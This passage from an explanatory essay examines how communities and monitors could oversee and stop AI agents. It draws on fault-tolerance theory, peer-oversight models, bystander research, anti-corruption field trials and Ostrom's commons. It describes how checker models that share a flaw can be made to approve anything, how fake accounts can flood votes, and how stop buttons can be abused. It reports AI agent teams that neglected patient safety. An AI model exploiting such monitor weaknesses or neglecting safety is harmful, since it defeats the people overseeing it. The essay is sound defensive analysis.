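They report no trial of such a market, and say that many of the measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". Some of the parts exist separately, but their record suggests caution. ERC-8004 provides identities and reputation, but it doesn't verify owners, and its ratings failed. When misconduct is rare, the AI overseer that takes deposits would mostly punish innocent agents unless it were far more accurate than the auditors Hall and Thompson tested. A person would have to hear appeals.

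Other parts of the plan conflict with an open community. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring details from the agents so that the agents couldn't learn to stay just below a threshold. But volunteers can't easily improve rules they aren't allowed to read. The market also needs some central administration, and the researchers warn that whoever gained control of it, human or AI, could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others.

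### One party with many accounts

Ratings and votes mean little if one party can pose as many participants. John Douceur described this as a Sybil attack in a 2002 paper and showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources.

The damage fake participants can do depends on how the community uses reports. If one report is enough to raise an alarm, they can't silence a genuine report, but they can bury it under false ones. If the majority decides, enough of them can outvote everyone else. Community Notes limits this by discounting agreement among accounts that usually rate alike. Requiring a deposit for each account makes an attack more expensive, but still lets a rich attacker buy more votes than a poor volunteer can. Verifying each participant's legal identity is a stronger defense,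 but would drive away people who can only report anonymously.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had none of these protections in early 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple program. People could also post as agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to tell which posts people had written. Until Moltbook fixed its database, a stranger could also take over any existing account.

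One person may have many uses for 88 agents, so owning them is not an attack in itself. It becomes a problem when others treat the agents as 88 independent opinions. A reader who saw a thousand Moltbook agents endorse a claim could not have known whether one person or a thousand owned them.

### How many faulty participants a group can tolerate

Even when every participant is real, some may lie or malfunction. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved how many such participants a group can tolerate and still reach a common decision by exchanging messages. If nobody can sign messages, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* who may behave in any way, including telling different things to different people. A group of four can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of 100 can tolerate 33.

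Three members are not enough to tolerate one faulty member. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl must agree whether to pause an agent. Ann tells Carl to continue, but Ben tells Carl that Ann told him to pause. Carl can't tell whether Ann gave them different instructions or Ben is lying about what she said. With a fourth member, Dana, the three who heard from Ann can compare her messages and follow the majority. If only one of the four is faulty, the honest ones will reach the same decision. Signed messages would also help, because Ben could show Carl Ann's signed instruction.

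The result guarantees agreement, but not a correct decision. If the honest members have all overlooked the same fault, they will agree that the agent's work is fine.

It also assumes that the group can count its members. Even if all 1.5 million Moltbook accounts had been honest, one person could have exceeded the threshold by registering another 750,000, because a group of 2.25 million can tolerate at most 749,999 dishonest accounts.

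#### One flaw in many copies

A threshold like this is most reliable when participants fail independently. Suppose seven of ten AI checkers are copies of one model, and someone finds a sentence that makes this model approve anything. If all ten read a log containing that sentence, seven become faulty, but the group can tolerate only three. Enlarging the group in the same proportions doesn't help, because 700 of 1,000 checkers would fail and the limit would be 333. The attacker doesn't need to create fake accounts, since copies of the vulnerable model already hold most of the votes.

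Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a single model, so a threshold based on the number of agents would have given little protection. A community would do better to count models. If four models have equal voting power, a flaw in one affects a quarter of the votes, which is within the limit. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. If the community expects that two of its models could fail on the same log, it needs seven models.

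## Who has the power to stop an agent

A community can agree that an agent is doing harm and still be unable to stop it. Whether the harm is prevented depends on who has the power to stop the agent and whether they use it.

### Counting who could have prevented a harm

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Sarah Mohsen and Pavel Naumov count the participants who hold such power. They treat a decision as a series of steps, with one participant choosing at each step, that ends either safely or in harm. A participant could have prevented a harmful outcome if, at some step on the way to it, she could have followed a plan that would have avoided harm no matter what everyone else did. A process has peer *k*-oversight if, on every path to harm, at least *k* participants could have prevented it.

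Their main example has six factories around three lakes. The factories take turns, and each must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it can reach. If a lake receives four loads, its fish die. Three AI agents, Red, Amber and Green, each choose the lake for two factories. The last column shows one sequence of choices that kills the fish in lake A.

| Factory | Lakes it can reach | Agent that chooses | Choice |
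| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A or B | Red | A |
| 2 | B or C | Amber | B |
| 3 | A or C | Green | A |
| 4 | A or B | Red | A |
| 5 | B or C | Amber | C |
| 6 | A or C | Green | A |

After three turns, lake A holds two loads and lake B holds one. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so A is the only lake that can still receive the four loads that would kill its fish. That happens only if factories 4 and 6 both choose A. Red controls one of these factories and Green the other, so either agent could have saved the fish, but Amber, which controls neither, could not.

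The same is true of every harmful sequence. If the first three loads go to three different lakes, no lake can end up with four loads. Otherwise, one lake has two loads, and the two remaining factories that can send loads to it belong to different agents. The arrangement therefore has two-oversight.

Two agents can provide the same guarantee as three. If one chooses for factories 1 to 3 and the other for factories 4 to 6, either can ensure that no lake receives more than three loads by spreading its own three over the three lakes. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if some division of control gives *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* agents does too. They also provide an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

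Adding participants can weaken the guarantee. In a smaller version with only factories 1 to 3, two loads in the same lake are enough to kill the fish there. A single agent that chooses for all three factories can always send the loads to different lakes. With a separate agent for each factory, the fish can die even though no agent could have prevented it alone. If the first agent chooses A and the second chooses C, the third kills the fish in one of those lakes whichever it chooses. The second could not have guaranteed safety by choosing B, because the third could still have chosen A.

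Majority votes have the same weakness. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents deciding by majority vote whether to kill a cat. If all three vote to kill it, none of them could have saved it by voting differently. If the rule required a unanimous vote to kill the cat, any one of them could have saved it. A community that wants more people to be able to prevent harm may therefore need to change its voting rule rather than recruit more voters.

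The guarantee covers only what participants could have done. Red and Green could both have saved the fish, and both let them die. To use this power, participants must also know what is already in the lakes, and two agents that run on the same model may misjudge the danger in the same way. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) treats it as a defect when two agents are responsible for the same harm, because each may leave it to the other to act. The two papers disagree about whether shared power is a safeguard or an excuse not to act, and the answer depends on how people and agents behave when they have it.

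### Whether people act when several could

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let students overhear what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% responded, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others, whom they could not see, were also listening. Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less responsible for acting when others could act too.

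The victim cares whether anybody responds. If five people each respond 31% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84

or 84%, almost the same as for one person who believes she is alone. By this estimate, four extra listeners would have made the victim no safer.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the research that followed and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had another person with them. When he was large and threatening, 44% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 40%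 of those who had company.

Evidence from real street conflicts is more hopeful. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by holding back an aggressor or comforting a victim. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The study did not measure whether the interventions worked.

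An agent's misconduct recorded in a log is probably more like the seizure than the street fight. It is quiet, it may be harmless, and the people reading the log can't see whether anyone else has reacted. A community could show them who has opened each report and whether anyone is dealing with it.

### Whether AI agents act when several could

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something similar with five Claude models. The researchers asked the models to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.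 All eight could edit the shared files, so any of them could have repaired a fault it found.

Programs written by teams usually missed more cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two remaining models. Catching fewer cases also saved money, so the gap partly reflects a different compromise between the two goals, but that compromise was not simply a deliberate choice. In the Mythos Preview runs, for example, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap across models.

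The most reliable approach was to name one coder as safety lead, with the job of checking the whole program and the authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Three other measures did not close the gap: telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, requiring coders to take concerns to the manager, and making each piece of work wait for a reviewer's approval.

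The same combination usually helped in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. In a third task, writing business proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues gave authority over the team to an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team's proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

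All these teams were made up of copies of one Claude model, so teams of different models may behave differently. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related weakness in language models, which reasoned less independently when told about peers, even without exchanging messages with them.

### Village roads and health clinics

Most volunteers who watch AI agents will have much less authority than that safety lead. To test what ordinary people can achieve with limited authority, economists and political scientists have randomly chosen which communities get help monitoring a public service.

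In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. He told some villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others, he distributed hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials had to explain their spending. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and checked prices and wages to estimate each road's actual cost. The table shows the share of reported spending that the engineers could not account for.

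| Measure and type of spending | Missing without the measure | Missing with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit: whole road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations: whole road | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations: wages | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Invitations: materials | 20.9% | 22.1% |

The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had no clear effect on total losses. They reduced missing wages, but wages were only about a fifth of the spending. A villager whose wages an official had stolen could hope to get them back, whereas missing gravel was a loss to the whole village. Villagers seem to have known more about theft of materials than theft of wages, so Olken thinks they lacked a personal reason to act rather than information.

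Villagers also rarely used the power they had. They agreed on a serious response, such as demanding money back or replacing an official, at only 3% of meetings. Some villages received anonymous comment forms, but these reduced losses only when schools distributed them. When village officials distributed the forms, they could direct them to their supporters.

The auditors had more power, though they seldom found enough evidence for a prosecution. They read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public shame and losing votes. Audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Missing spending there fell to about 6%. But some officials may have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check for. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the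 road.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that public participation had substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that this effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect auditors to do it. If so, announcing a professional audit of an AI company could lead volunteers to check less, even though the auditor can't look at everything.

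#### Two trials in Uganda

In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported a much more successful experiment with 50 rural clinics in Uganda. Villagers received information about their clinic's performance, then met its staff to agree on improvements. A year later, more people used the clinics, babies weighed more, and deaths among children under five had fallen by about a third. *Power to the people?*, a later reanalysis of the data by Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, confirmed the original results.

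Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, modelled a larger trial on this one, with 187 health centres and 7,288 households. After 20 months, they found no effect on how closely villagers monitored their clinic, how often they used it, or child mortality. But staff treated patients slightly better, and clinics ran out of important drugs less often. The staff seem to have responded to the programme itself, since villagers put no more pressure on them than before.

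One explanation is that the villagers could not punish a clinic that served them badly. Treatment improved nearly twice as much where local officials with that power attended the meetings. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so this comparison is only suggestive. The programme also reached few people directly, and fewer than 20% of households had heard of the meetings.

The larger trial does not show that the earlier one was wrong. Health in Uganda had improved a great deal in the ten years between them, which left less room for further gains. The programme did reduce child mortality in the areas of the larger trial where it was still high at the start. Community monitoring may therefore help most where a service is failing badly. This is a reason to expect more from it with new and unreliable agents than with agents whose developers have already fixed the obvious faults.

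### When users of a shared resource watch one another

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that their members monitored one another, often because the rules made it easy and worthwhile. On some irrigation canals, farmers take water in turn. The next farmer waits beside the canal, so he sees if the farmer before him takes too long, and that farmer sees if he starts early. Each enforces the rule for everyone else by protecting his own water, without special effort.

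Where monitoring took more work, some communities paid for it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught people grazing too many cows kept half the fine. Penalties in these communities usually started small and rose with repeated or serious offences. A small first penalty reminds an honest person who has made a mistake that others are watching, without driving her away.

Ostrom studied what long-lasting communities had in common, so her cases do not show how often a new community with the same rules would succeed. Her farmers also knew one another and expected to share the canal for decades, whereas an AI agent's owner may be a stranger who can leave at any time. But the farmers went to the canal for a personal benefit similar to the one that drew Indonesian workers to the meetings about wages. A community can expect the most careful monitoring from people whose own files, money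 or servers an agent could damage, and it could give them a way to stop the agent.

### Four ways to stop an agent

The designs differ in what happens when everybody stays silent and how many people can be sure of preventing a harm. The last column uses Mohsen and Naumov's definition, under which a person has this power only if nobody else can undo what she does.

| Design | If nobody does anything | Who can be sure of preventing the harm |
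| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by two parties | The action does not happen | Both parties |
| Delay for objections | The action goes ahead | Anyone who can object, if one objection is final |
| Stop that anyone can trigger | The agent continues | Anyone who can trigger it, if nobody can lift the stop |
| Appeal to a named authority | The earlier decision stands | The authority, if she can also act without an appeal |

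Srinivasan and colleagues tested versions of the first and last designs. The figures below for all four designs are invented to show how each could fail.

#### Approval by two parties

Requiring two approvers to agree suits actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If each approver catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, and they judge independently, together they catch 96% and wrongly refuse about 4%. But an approver who knows that someone else will also look may read less carefully. If each reads only half the requests and approves the rest unread, together they catch 64%, less than the 80% that one approver who read everything would catch. Approval by reviewers may have failed in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams partly because the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed.

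A wrongful refusal does the most damage when the action is urgent, such as cutting off an attacker, so protective actions should probably not need two approvals. Either approver can also withhold approval until they get a favour in return. The second approval adds no protection if both approvers work for the agent's owner, or if one person controls both accounts.

#### A delay in which anyone may object

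In this arrangement, the agent announces an action and waits for objections. If 100 members each have a 1% chance of reading the announcement in time, the chance that at least one does is only 63%. In July 2026, one agent gave its peers 40 seconds, which would be useless to people who were asleep or busy. A longer wait gives more people a chance to object, but it delays every harmless action.

Wrongful objections become more common as the community grows. If each of 100 members objects to one harmless action in 1,000, and they choose independently, they block 9.5% of harmless actions. A rival could object to everything, and a dishonest owner could announce hundreds of actions at once so that nobody reads the dangerous one. A community could limit how many announcements an owner may have open, and let an objection lapse after a day unless a second member supports it. Requiring a second member's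 support would prevent one person from blocking actions indefinitely, but it would also let a dangerous action proceed if only one member recognized the danger.

#### A stop that any participant can trigger

A stop button lets people halt an agent that is already running, as editors can with many Wikipedia bots. The button has to cut off the agent's access to computers and accounts, because the agent might ignore a request to stop.

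The more a wrongful stop costs, the surer someone should be before pressing the button. If a needless pause costs $200 and the harm would cost $10,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about 2%. If the needless pause costs $5,000, perhaps because a hospital relies on the agent, that threshold rises to 33%. Stopping an agent halfway through moving files may also leave them in a worse state than letting it finish. If the agent can resume where it left off, a mistaken pause does less damage, so people can act on weaker evidence.

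Attackers could also use the button to switch off a security agent just before breaking in. Short pauses that end automatically do not fully solve this. If 100 accounts can each pause an agent for ten minutes, one after another, they can keep it idle for more than 16 hours. The community would have to limit the total time each agent can be stopped by unconfirmed pauses, and give security agents a backup. Like the communities Ostrom studied, it could increase the penalty for repeated mistakes, with a warning for the first needless stop and a temporary loss of the button after several.

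#### Appeal to a named authority

An appeal gives someone whose warning the operator ignored another chance to be heard, and lets an operator challenge a wrongful stop. Naming the person who decides appeals also makes it clear who is responsible. That person should also look for problems rather than just wait for appeals. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis teams, requiring the coding agents to take their concerns to the manager did not help, because agents that hadn't noticed a problem had nothing to report. The safety lead helped because its job was to check the whole program and it had the power to change it.

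A slow authority makes wrongful stops last longer, and an operator or a rival could flood the authority with appeals. The company that runs the agent could also appoint an authority who lifts every stop. Under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, if an authority can lift any stop, no other member can be sure of preventing harm. Making stops final would restore that power, but one mistaken or malicious member could then block useful work permanently. A community could let either of two independent approvers permanently refuse any action that nobody can undo, and allow appeals against all other stops.
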